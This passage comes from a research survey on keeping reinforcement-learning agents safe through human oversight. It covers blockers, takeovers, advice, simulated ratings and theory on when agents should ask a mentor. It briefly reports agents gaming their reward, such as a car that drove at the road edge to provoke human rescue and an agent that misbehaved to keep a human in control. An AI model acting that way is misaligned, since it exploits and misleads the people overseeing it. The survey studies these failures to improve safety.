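Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. This strongly suggests that the agent was forgetting. A neural network stores everything it learns in the same adjustable weights. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties there, but it keeps adjusting its weights to improve the rest of its play, which can gradually erase the avoidance. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability was near 0.3, the agent would soon repeat the catastrophe and learn to avoid it again.

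This is why the Blocker is never removed. The agent it protects also forgets, but its attempts do no harm because the Blocker stops them. If someone removed the Blocker because the agent had behaved well for a long time, the catastrophes would start again.

### How much human time it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time $C$ as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

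where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. The total is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

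The agent in that experiment was a beginner and kept heading for the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples to train the classifier would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

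A more careful agent therefore takes longer to oversee, because the Blocker needs examples of catastrophes to learn from and a careful agent rarely provides them. In Space Invaders, after the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was safe. It almost never went under the other two, so the Blocker would have learned nothing about them. The researchers estimated that waiting for the agent to get there would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

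Evans's figures for self-driving cars show the same effect. Google's test cars went 1,244 miles between human interventions in 2015 and 5,128 miles in 2016, at an average speed of about 30 miles an hour. Collecting 120 interventions, which is surely too few to train a Blocker for driving, would have taken about 5,000 hours in 2015 and, because the cars had improved, about 20,500 hours in 2016.

Oversight also takes more human time under this formula when dangers are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and RL agents in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to visit all of those rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching them would take a person a year or more, while Evans's slides give a figure of about three years.

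Their proposed remedies mostly reduce $\rho$ or $N_{\text{cat}}$. A reckless agent that seeks out catastrophes while a human is there to block them would supply examples quickly. If the overseer explained why an action is dangerous, the Blocker might learn from fewer examples. The agent could also call the overseer only near unfamiliar or dangerous states, if it can recognise them.

### Learning from takeovers

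Since the 2017 Atari experiments, researchers have found ways for agents to learn more from each intervention. A blocked agent learns only that one action was bad. If the overseer takes the controls instead, the agent also sees how to get out of danger.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) applied this to driving. It builds on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions. A program that only copies good driving makes small errors and drifts into positions the expert was never in, where it has nothing to copy. An earlier method, DAgger, addresses this by letting the learner drive part of the time while the expert supplies corrections. But DAgger randomly chooses who has control at every time step, so the steering seems to lag and people drive worse. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over, steers back to safety without interruption, and then returns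 control. The program trains only on these recoveries and an initial set of demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Its policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Those last two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the comparison as a reason for further tests.

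HG-DAgger also records how uncertain the learner was whenever the human took over, and uses these records to set the level of uncertainty that counts as dangerous. In simulation, the trained policy collided 12 times as often when it started in states above this threshold as in states below it. The takeovers can therefore help identify where the learner is likely to fail, as well as teach it how to drive.

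#### When the learner relies on rescue

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used human takeovers to train a simulated car without any reward from the environment. Their method, HACO, learns to rate the human's action above the one it replaced. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and a person at a steering wheel drove for 27% of the steps. The car had about 30 safety violations during training, compared with 2,768 for the best ordinary RL agent. After training, HACO reached its destination in 83% of tests and the RL agent in 82%.

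However, the RL agent needed a million steps. It had 2.8 violations per thousand steps, compared with 1.0 for the supervised HACO car, so most of HACO's advantage came from learning faster. The person at the wheel did not prevent every accident.

HACO also charges the agent for each takeover. When Li and colleagues removed this charge, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the human would then take over and produce highly rated actions. Without a human, it drove off the road and never reached its destination. The size of the charge matters too. With a fixed charge for every takeover, the car learned not to move at all. Li and colleagues blame slow human reactions: by the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and the charge then falls on the correction. HACO therefore charges

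$$C(s,a_n)=1-\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the agent's action $a_n$ and the human's, each treated as a list of numbers for steering and acceleration. If they agree, the charge is 0, and if they are opposite, it is 2. Li and colleagues ran each of these variants only once, but complete failure in both cases is hard to put down to chance.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplified the method by giving the human's action a value of 1 and the action it replaced a value of −1, then spreading these values to earlier states. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an action that leads to a state where the human's action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.9, and the action before that gets 0.81. They had first tried giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step under human control, but it learned to misbehave to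 keep the human in control.

Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the human approves. But the human may not have noticed a problem, which can also happen when someone giving ratings stays silent.

### From safety to speed

In robotics, takeovers are now used to make training faster as well as safer. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person uses a small hand-held controller to correct a robot arm while it practises. The robot learns from these corrections by RL, with a reward for completing the task, so it can improve on what the person showed it. Most tasks, including inserting a memory card into a computer and assembling parts of an IKEA shelf, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The robots then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each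 task. Imitation methods, mostly HG-DAgger with the same number of corrections, averaged about 50% success.

The corrections made a large difference. Robots trained with 200 demonstrations but no corrections had an average success rate of 49% across three tasks, ranging from 0% at fitting a car dashboard to 100% at flipping an object in a pan. For the robots that did receive corrections, the share of steps under human control fell to zero as training went on.

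This is impressive for a robot learning from camera images in an afternoon, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The arm's low-level controller also limited how hard the arm could push, so the person was not the only protection.

Researchers have since tried to get the same results with less human work. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), robots reached 90% success on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished at 92% to 100%. To allow for the person's reaction time, the method lowers the value of up to ten actions before each takeover, which covers about one second. The person can also mark a state as unrecoverable, and the robot then learns to value that state as a failure. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) reports a 28% cut in human effort across six tasks.

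In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had a program handle most interventions. The program chooses between letting the robot continue, steering it back towards a successful demonstration, and running a pre-programmed routine. A person controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL. The robots succeeded in 90% of tests, compared with 84% under HIL-SERL. Automatic help still accounted for more than half of all steps. The remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the robot was prone to entering unsafe states.

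The 0.77% is the share of steps under human control, whereas the labour formula counts all the time spent watching. Lin and colleagues kept the human override as a safety measure, so someone has to watch the robot throughout, ready to stop it at any moment. Their program greatly reduces how much a person has to steer, but it reduces watching time only if someone trusts it to catch every dangerous action, which is the same condition the Blocker had to meet.

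### What a takeover means

Saunders and colleagues could treat every block as evidence of a catastrophe because their overseers blocked only catastrophic actions. Human takeovers of robots are harder to interpret. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when it was stalling. The human's action had a higher estimated long-term value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A Blocker trained on such takeovers might learn to stop a robot for being slow rather than for being dangerous.

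*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording why each takeover began, what the robot was about to do, and what happened next. For example, an operator may take over from a robot washing a cup to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup or to finish the job, and only the first is a warning. The survey also notes that fewer takeovers do not show improvement if failures are increasing. Takeovers fall and failures rise when an overseer stops paying attention.

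### The infant whom someone catches

The new walkers who stepped off a 90 cm drop had apparently not recognised the danger, but they were unharmed because an experimenter caught them. The Blocker protected the Pong agent in the same way. The agent had no danger to recognise beyond the penalty for going to the bottom of the screen, because nothing in Pong makes that area dangerous.

The Blocker stops an action before it reaches the environment, so the agent never observes what the action would have done, and its only evidence is the penalty. The experimenter, however, lets the infant step and lose balance, which gives the infant some evidence about the slope itself. In this respect the experimenter resembles the human in HG-DAgger, who waits until the car is in trouble before taking over. The Blocker is more like a stair gate, which works without anyone watching but gives an infant no practice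 on stairs.

The car learned from being rescued to drive at the edge of the road, but Karasik and colleagues report that infants grow more careful with repeated testing. A likely reason is that infants find losing their balance unpleasant even when someone catches them, while the car, which received no penalty for takeovers, only benefited from rescue. The two cases suggest that a learner comes to depend on rescue when being rescued has no downside, though nobody seems to have tested this in infants by varying how unpleasant the fall is.

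## Advice and ratings given before the agent acts

Advice gives a robot more information than a veto, which shows only that someone rejected one action. At the top of a staircase, for example, an adviser could convey that climbing down backwards is safer than stepping forwards, and the robot could use this on another staircase with nobody watching. However, a veto can stop the robot, while advice leaves the choice to it. A robot that misunderstands the advice, or gives it too little weight, can still fall.

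The distinction is unclear in practice because, in several of the methods below, the agent immediately carries out the adviser's recommendation and chooses for itself only when it later meets a similar situation.

### Parenting

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, loosely modelled an algorithm on how people raise children. It has four components.

| Component | What happens | Counterpart in raising a child |
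|---|---|---|
| Guidance | In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses, offers two actions and performs the one the parent prefers | Telling a toddler "no" |
| Preferences | The agent records clips of its behaviour, and the parent later picks the better of two | Talking to an older child afterwards |
| Direct policy learning | The agent trains its policy to predict the parent's choices | Obedience |
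| Maturation | The clips gradually get longer | Growing up |

The agent decides whether to ask for guidance by counting how many times, $f$, it has already asked in the same kind of surroundings. It asks with probability $p^f$, where the designers choose $p$. Frye and Feige tested this in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into water, which ends the episode. Suppose it stands for the first time on a square with water to the left and land on the other three sides.

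1. It has never asked in such surroundings, so $f$ is 0 and it is certain to ask.
2. It draws two actions from its policy, say left and up.
3. The parent prefers up, so the agent moves up. If both actions had led into water, the parent would have answered "neither" and the agent would have drawn again.
4. The agent stores the answer and adjusts its policy to predict such answers better.
5. The next time it has water on its left, anywhere on the grid, $f$ is 1 and it asks with probability $p$. If it doesn't ask, it follows its adjusted policy.

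In step 4, the agent reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\pi(\text{up})}{\pi(\text{up})+\pi(\text{left})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that its policy gives to each action. If the policy gives 0.2 to up and 0.3 to left, the fraction is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. If training lowers left to 0.05, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The agent therefore becomes less likely to step into the water without ever having done so.

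Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch 1,000 times with each of four methods and counted the deaths before the agent had learned the best policy.

| Method | Average deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons of clips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 2,300 | None | None |
| Parenting without guidance | 47 | None | 51 |
| Parenting, $p=0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p=0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

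In both the second and fourth rows, the parent answered about 50 questions, but the agent died 47 times when the answers came after its actions and less than once when they came before. Asking early therefore made the agent safe without extra effort from the parent. The cautious agent was slow to stop asking. With $p$ at 0.99, it would need 69 questions in the same surroundings before its chance of asking again fell to a half.

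Frye and Feige obtained these results with an ideal parent, a program that calculated the value of each action exactly, and they acknowledge that real people would make mistakes. The agent would learn those mistakes because it does not weigh the parent's answer against its own evidence. The 18-month-olds who refused to walk down impossible slopes, whatever their mothers advised, were safer because they did not always obey.

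The rule for asking also depends on what counts as the same surroundings. In the gridworld, the surroundings were the four neighbouring squares, which show whether water is within one step. A kitchen looks the same whether the stove is hot or cold, so a robot that compared only appearances might stop asking too soon. Frye and Feige suggest that a neural network could judge familiarity in more complex settings, but they did not test this.

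### How the agent outperforms its parent

An agent that only predicts its parent's next choice cannot plan further ahead than the parent. Maturation addresses this by letting the parent judge results. A parent who would never have thought of a clever first move may still prefer it after seeing what it leads to.

The agent begins with pairs of one-action clips. One clip in each pair shows the action it would currently choose, and the other shows a different action from the same starting point. When its choices settle, it moves on to clips of two actions, then three. The policy being trained chooses only the first action of each clip. In a two-action clip, the policy already trained on one-action clips chooses the second.

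Frye and Feige explain this arrangement with a chess player whose parent can see only one move ahead. If the new policy chose both moves, the second might prepare a checkmate two moves later. The parent would see no point in that move and might give the clip a lower rating. The older policy instead chooses the second move, whose benefit the parent can recognise.

In their idealised analysis, the parent adds the reward earned during the clip to the reward $V_p$ that the parent could earn by taking over at the end. An agent trained on one-action clips then achieves

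$$W_1(s)=\max_a\,\bigl(r+V_p(s')\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a$ and $s'$ is the state it leads to. Each longer clip adds one more step of planning:

$$W_n(s)=\max_a\,\bigl(r+W_{n-1}(s')\bigr).$$

This is value iteration, a standard method for calculating the best policy, starting from the parent's own skill. The proof requires perfect feedback and a policy that has settled in every relevant state before the clips get longer.

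The test was a garden where plants dry out at random and the agent has ten steps to water them. The parent's strategy, walking clockwise round the edge, watered about two plants per episode. The agent learned from 1,000 of this parent's comparisons at each clip length from one to four, and ended close to the best possible score. An ordinary RL agent averaged more than five plants, but only after Frye and Feige removed a bucket that makes every plant look watered to an agent standing in it. They could leave the bucket in for the parented agent because the parent never preferred a clip in which the agent stepped into it.

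Maturation improves skill more than safety. The agent must perform its new behaviour before the parent can compare the clips, so earlier guidance must already have ruled out anything fatal. Maturation also requires much more feedback from the parent. The agent needed 4,000 comparisons for a ten-step gardening task, whereas it learned to stay out of the water after about 50 questions.

### Rating behaviour that has not happened

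A person can also rate dangerous behaviour safely if the agent only simulates it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST to do this. It has three stages:

1. The agent learns a simulator of its environment from recorded behaviour, which could be random movement or a person's safe demonstrations.
2. It generates imagined behaviour in the simulator. A person labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Together they form the reward model.
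3. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent acts in the real environment. It plans ahead with the simulator and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

In one of the tasks, a good moment earned a reward of 1, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. If the networks predict a 30% chance that a move is good, a 60% chance that it is neutral and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The agent would stand still instead, so the labels can work as a warning even when danger is unlikely.

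Random imagined behaviour would waste the person's time, so ReQueST looks for behaviour that meets one of four criteria:

- The networks disagree most about how to label it. The person's answer is then likely to change the reward model.
- It has the highest predicted reward. If the person disagrees, the reward model contains an error that the agent would have exploited.
- It has the lowest predicted reward. This supplies examples of danger, which ordinary behaviour rarely includes.
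- It differs most from anything already labelled. This helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide.

Each search maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how well the imagined behaviour $\tau$ meets the criterion and $p$ is its probability according to the simulator. Lowering $\lambda$ allows less realistic behaviour, which may be more informative but harder for a person to understand.

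In a navigation task on a flat square, the agent trained near the goal in one corner and was tested from the opposite corner, with a trap in the way. ReQueST correctly identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only on labels for their real behaviour had never come across the trap during training, and fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model at first predicted a higher reward for going past the goal than for reaching it. The search for high predicted reward exposed this error, and labels for imagined positions past the goal corrected it.

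Agents avoided the trap more often than they reached the goal. A chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, shows the success rate for reaching the goal fluctuating between about 60% and 80%. In a car-racing game, ReQueST's best reward was near 1,700, while the alternatives stayed below 1,000. Removing the search for low predicted reward lowered performance most in this game, presumably because the reward model was then trained on too few examples of driving off the road. A program supplied the labels in all of these experiments.

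### Whether the agent can simulate places it has not visited

With ReQueST, users can give feedback on a danger before the agent acts only if the simulator can produce that danger. The navigation task hardly tests this limitation, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rule for movement into the simulator by hand. The rule (new position equals old position plus velocity, with some noise) is the same everywhere on the square, including in the trap. They also set $\lambda$ to zero and let each query be a single jump from the starting point to any position, possible or not, so the user was in effect labelling positions on the square.

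A second experiment, on recognising handwritten digits, had a similar shortcut. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but the image generator had learned from all ten. When Reddy and colleagues tested agents under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The simulator for the racing game did have to learn from images, but it learned from random driving, which can itself take the car off the road.

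Reddy and colleagues call the navigation task a sanity check, and it shows that ReQueST finds a trap that its simulator can represent. A harder question is whether an agent can get such a simulator without first visiting the trap. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) came closer to answering it, with real people.

The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a simulated camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors provided the data for the simulator by spending 160 hours exploring the arena and trying not to fall. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing, with the lowest score for getting too close to the edge.

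An ordinary RL agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate three and an agent that moved randomly ate one. When simple labels replaced the curves, the ReQueST agent ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

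Rahtz and colleagues also discarded every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator on the rest and collected new ratings for it. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a danger absent from its simulator's training data. However, the agent only had to recognise the edge, not simulate the fall correctly. The edge appeared in many of the safe recordings, and the contractor had given low scores to going near it.

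Some dangers have no visible boundary. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead, hoping that the simulator generalises from plastic to porcelain. So the assumption holds for places that a person has approached safely, or that resemble places where failure does little harm, but it is doubtful for anything else.

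Simulated apples also flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes broke down into a jumble of colours. The simulator was too unreliable for Rahtz and colleagues to check an agent's safety over a whole episode, so they chose some settings for the reward model by running agents in the real arena. They admit this would not be an option where a fall does real harm. Better video models would probably reduce the blur, but they would still need information about how an unfamiliar place behaves.

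### Advice on a budget

Both designs assume an adviser who will respond any number of times. Research on action advising studies how an agent can best use a limited number of recommendations. It goes back to *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), in which the learner asked a teacher what to do whenever it was unsure.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the decision to the teacher, an RL agent that had already mastered the task. It watches the student and can recommend an action a fixed number of times. Under their importance rule, the teacher gives advice in state $s$ only if

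$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

reaches a threshold, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the teacher expects after action $a$. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose that the teacher expects 1,500 points after turning left and 1,450 after turning right. The difference is 50, so with a threshold of 200 the teacher saves its advice. If a ghost to the right lowers the second figure to 1,100, the difference is 400 and the teacher recommends turning left.

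Teachers could give 1,000 recommendations, about half the number of moves in one good game, to students that trained for 1,000 games. For students with the more detailed view of the game, advice on the first 1,000 moves made no significant difference to how fast they learned, but advice on important moves helped significantly. The comparison slightly favours advising on important moves, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best.

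Advice worked even better when students announced their next action and the teacher corrected only important mistakes. If announcements are impractical, the teacher can predict the student's next action from its past behaviour, which worked almost as well in some tests. Some students also outperformed their teachers. Teachers with a simpler view of the game, who averaged about 2,600 points, sped up the learning of students capable of 3,800.

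Torrey and Taylor took their measure of importance from Clouse, who had calculated it from the learner's values to estimate confidence. They calculate it from the teacher's values instead, and treat a large difference as a reason to give advice. In Clouse's version, a large difference suggests that the learner already knows what to do and needs no advice, although a learner can be confident and wrong.

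Later researchers measure uncertainty more directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car follows an expert program's advice for five steps when it detects an unfamiliar or risky situation, and must then drive alone for at least five. It detects unfamiliar situations by how much several networks disagree about what will happen, and risky ones, such as a junction with a blocked view, by how widely the worst outcomes of its chosen action vary.

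In fairly heavy traffic, the car trained with expert advice succeeded in 74% of tests taken without the expert, compared with 67% for a car trained without advice. The gain disappeared when the expert helped for only one step at a time. When advice was available for 75% of training instead of 50%, success fell to 64%, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. They trained each version only three times, and results varied by about five percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

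The car asks for advice when its uncertainty is high compared with its recent past. This avoids having to guess a fixed threshold in advance, but a car that has been in danger for some time would come to treat that level of uncertainty as normal. During the tests, the car could also brake to a stop when uncertainty about its chosen action passed a preset limit, and success rose to 76%. Stopping is a useful fallback when the car has no one left to ask, as long as stopping is safe.

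### Language models as advisers

A language model can give advice at any hour and on almost any subject, but each call costs time and money. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, argue that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. In an unfamiliar state, every plausible answer may lead to the same action. Their agent first predicts the possible answers and what it would do after each one. It asks only if

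$$\hat\Delta-\beta\ge c,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted gain, $\beta$ is a margin for error and $c$ is the cost of the call. After receiving the advice, it makes a separate check on the recommended action and can refuse it.

In one test, an agent had to find an object in a small simulated room. Without advice, it scored 0.093. With advice at every step, which took 3,408 calls to a language model, it scored 0.056, because the model kept overriding a policy that was improving. An agent that asked for advice selectively scored 0.122 with 75 calls. On a second task, selective asking did not help, but the agent did not detect this and kept asking.

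These results support asking for advice less often, but they provide little support for the elaborate rule for when to ask. An agent that made the same number of calls at the beginning did about as well, and the advantage over no advice had faded by episode 500. To satisfy the assumptions of their proof, Shihab and colleagues would have needed a margin for error so large that the agent never asked. The check on recommended actions was also fairly weak, since the agent accepted about 47% of deliberately corrupted advice, compared with 65% of correct advice. The advisers were small models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so constant advice from a better model might do less harm.

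Language models can also ask for advice. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) describes robots, trained by RL in simulation, that can ask a person to clarify an ambiguous request. The robot is penalised only for questions beyond a set limit. Higher limits led to more successes, but also to more questions than the tasks required. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model learns when to consult a larger one, and a second small model learns to write the question. The second model's training favours questions that make sense on their own, get a short enough answer and lead to a correct solution. A robot asking about a staircase would also need to write questions that make sense on their own, because an adviser who cannot see the stairs must rely on the robot's description.

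### Who starts, what the signal says and what remains

*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) divides action advising into exchanges started by the teacher, the student or both. The other designs can be divided the same way.

| Design | Who starts the exchange | What the signal says | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | The agent, in unfamiliar surroundings or with recorded clips | Which of two actions or clips is better | A policy and the parent's stored answers |
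| ReQueST | The agent, with imagined behaviour | How good or dangerous each moment is | A reward model and a simulator |
| Importance advising | The teacher, when a mistake would be costly | Which action to take | Its own updated estimates of value |
| Uncertainty-based advising | The agent, when it is unsure | Which action to take | Its own updated estimates of value |
| Selective use of a language model | The agent, when the predicted gain exceeds the cost | Which action to take, subject to a check | Its own updated estimates of value |

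A teacher who gives advice without being asked can warn an agent that sees no danger, much as a parent can shout to an infant who is not looking. But that teacher has to watch all the time, while one who waits for the agent to ask is free until it does.

Ratings also carry over to new tasks better than advice does. "Turn left" may be wrong when the goal changes, but a low rating for the edge of a platform remains useful whatever the agent is trying to reach. This is why ReQueST's agent could start from a new corner and still avoid the trap. However, an agent that gets ratings instead of advice has to work out a safe route for itself.

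Neural networks can forget what they have learned, as the Pong agents did once the penalties stopped. Parenting guards against this by continuing to train on the parent's old answers, and ReQueST by keeping the reward model fixed while the agent acts. A student that has used up its advice is less protected because further learning can overwrite what the advice taught it. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the student train a separate model of the teacher's recommendations, which it can consult after the advice budget runs out. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the student uses its uncertainty to choose between asking the teacher, consulting such a model and following its own policy.

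## What can be proved about agents that ask for help

Advice made the agents in these experiments safer, but the most cautious of Frye and Feige's gridworld agents still died 0.6 times on average. Even a small risk at each step makes failure likely over a long enough life. As in the earlier calculation for agents without resets, a 0.1% risk at every step leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, an agent must keep the risk to about one in 100,000 per step.

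The usual standard in learning theory, that regret per step shrinks towards zero, is therefore too weak to ensure survival. Suppose an agent built to run for $T$ steps has an average risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step. That is 10% over 100 steps and 1% over 10,000, so the agent meets the usual standard. But its chance of surviving the whole run falls from about one in 38,000 to practically zero, because the total risk (the average times the number of steps) grows from 10 to 100. Survival becomes nearly certain only if the total risk shrinks towards zero. Learning theorists call the weaker standard sublinear regret and the stricter one subconstant regret.

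### Why an agent should not try everything

Another common standard, asymptotic optimality, is more lenient because past mistakes don't count against the agent. It requires that, in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated if no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

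The proof starts with an agent that has tried a risky sequence of actions several times and then given it up. A computer could simulate an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more attempt. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every attempt, so the agent keeps repeating the sequence as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If every attempt carries the same small chance of destroying the agent, one eventually will, unless the opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer gets these opportunities incapacitated, since an agent that can't reach anything dangerous can do very little in the real world.

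As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to learn whether it could fly.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee and weighing what it might learn against what it might lose. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until an unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent initially believes there is an even chance that the second action's rewards will never start. At the first step, trying the second action is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops. It may miss a reward, but the same reasoning would keep it from jumping.

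Cohen and colleagues' agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who chooses the action whenever the agent hands over control. Mentee hands over more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over falls to zero. Unlike someone who blocks actions, the mentor does not have to recognise danger, because many dangerous plans are so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never carry them out anyway.

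### The chance of surviving each step

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) measures an agent's success by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps. At each step $t$, the agent observes an input $x_t$, such as the angle of a slope, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or queries the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent tries to maximize.

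The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which need not be the best one. When the agent queries the mentor, it sees the mentor's action for the current input, and that action takes effect. The agent never observes the payoffs, because a person who crosses a road safely doesn't find out whether the chance of doing so was 99% or 99.99%. It can learn only from the mentor's answers.

Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's:

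$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the mentor would get through all $T$ steps with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. (In the slides for their conference talk, the three take the logarithm of each product before subtracting, which compares the two chances by their ratio.) They want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to fall to zero as $T$ grows.

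This kind of guarantee is only as good as the mentor, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe. If an application has no such mentor, they suggest it may be better to avoid that application.

The agent also needs a way to use an answer more than once, since it may never see exactly the same input twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalisation. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

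$$\bigl|\mu_t\bigl(x,\pi^m(x)\bigr)-\mu_t\bigl(x,\pi^m(x')\bigr)\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The first term is the chance of surviving input $x$ by doing what the mentor would do there. The second is the chance of surviving $x$ by doing what the mentor would do at $x'$. Under the condition, using the mentor's action from $x'$ at $x$ lowers the chance of survival by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose $L$ is 0.01 per degree and the mentor walks down a slope of 10°. Then walking down a slope of 12° is at most two percentage points riskier than whatever the mentor would do at 12°.

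Some condition like this is necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly.

### Why occasional questions are not always enough

Even with local generalisation, an agent that asks for help only occasionally can be almost certain to meet catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In that case, the agent is almost certain to meet catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. To avoid this in general, the agent would have to query the mentor on some fixed share of its steps for as long as it runs.

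The proof uses an environment in which the right action changes very often. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is split into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalisation, and an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

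Suppose that $L$ is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. The wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, so the agent's average risk per step is about 0.001%. But its chance of surviving all million steps is less than one in 50,000.

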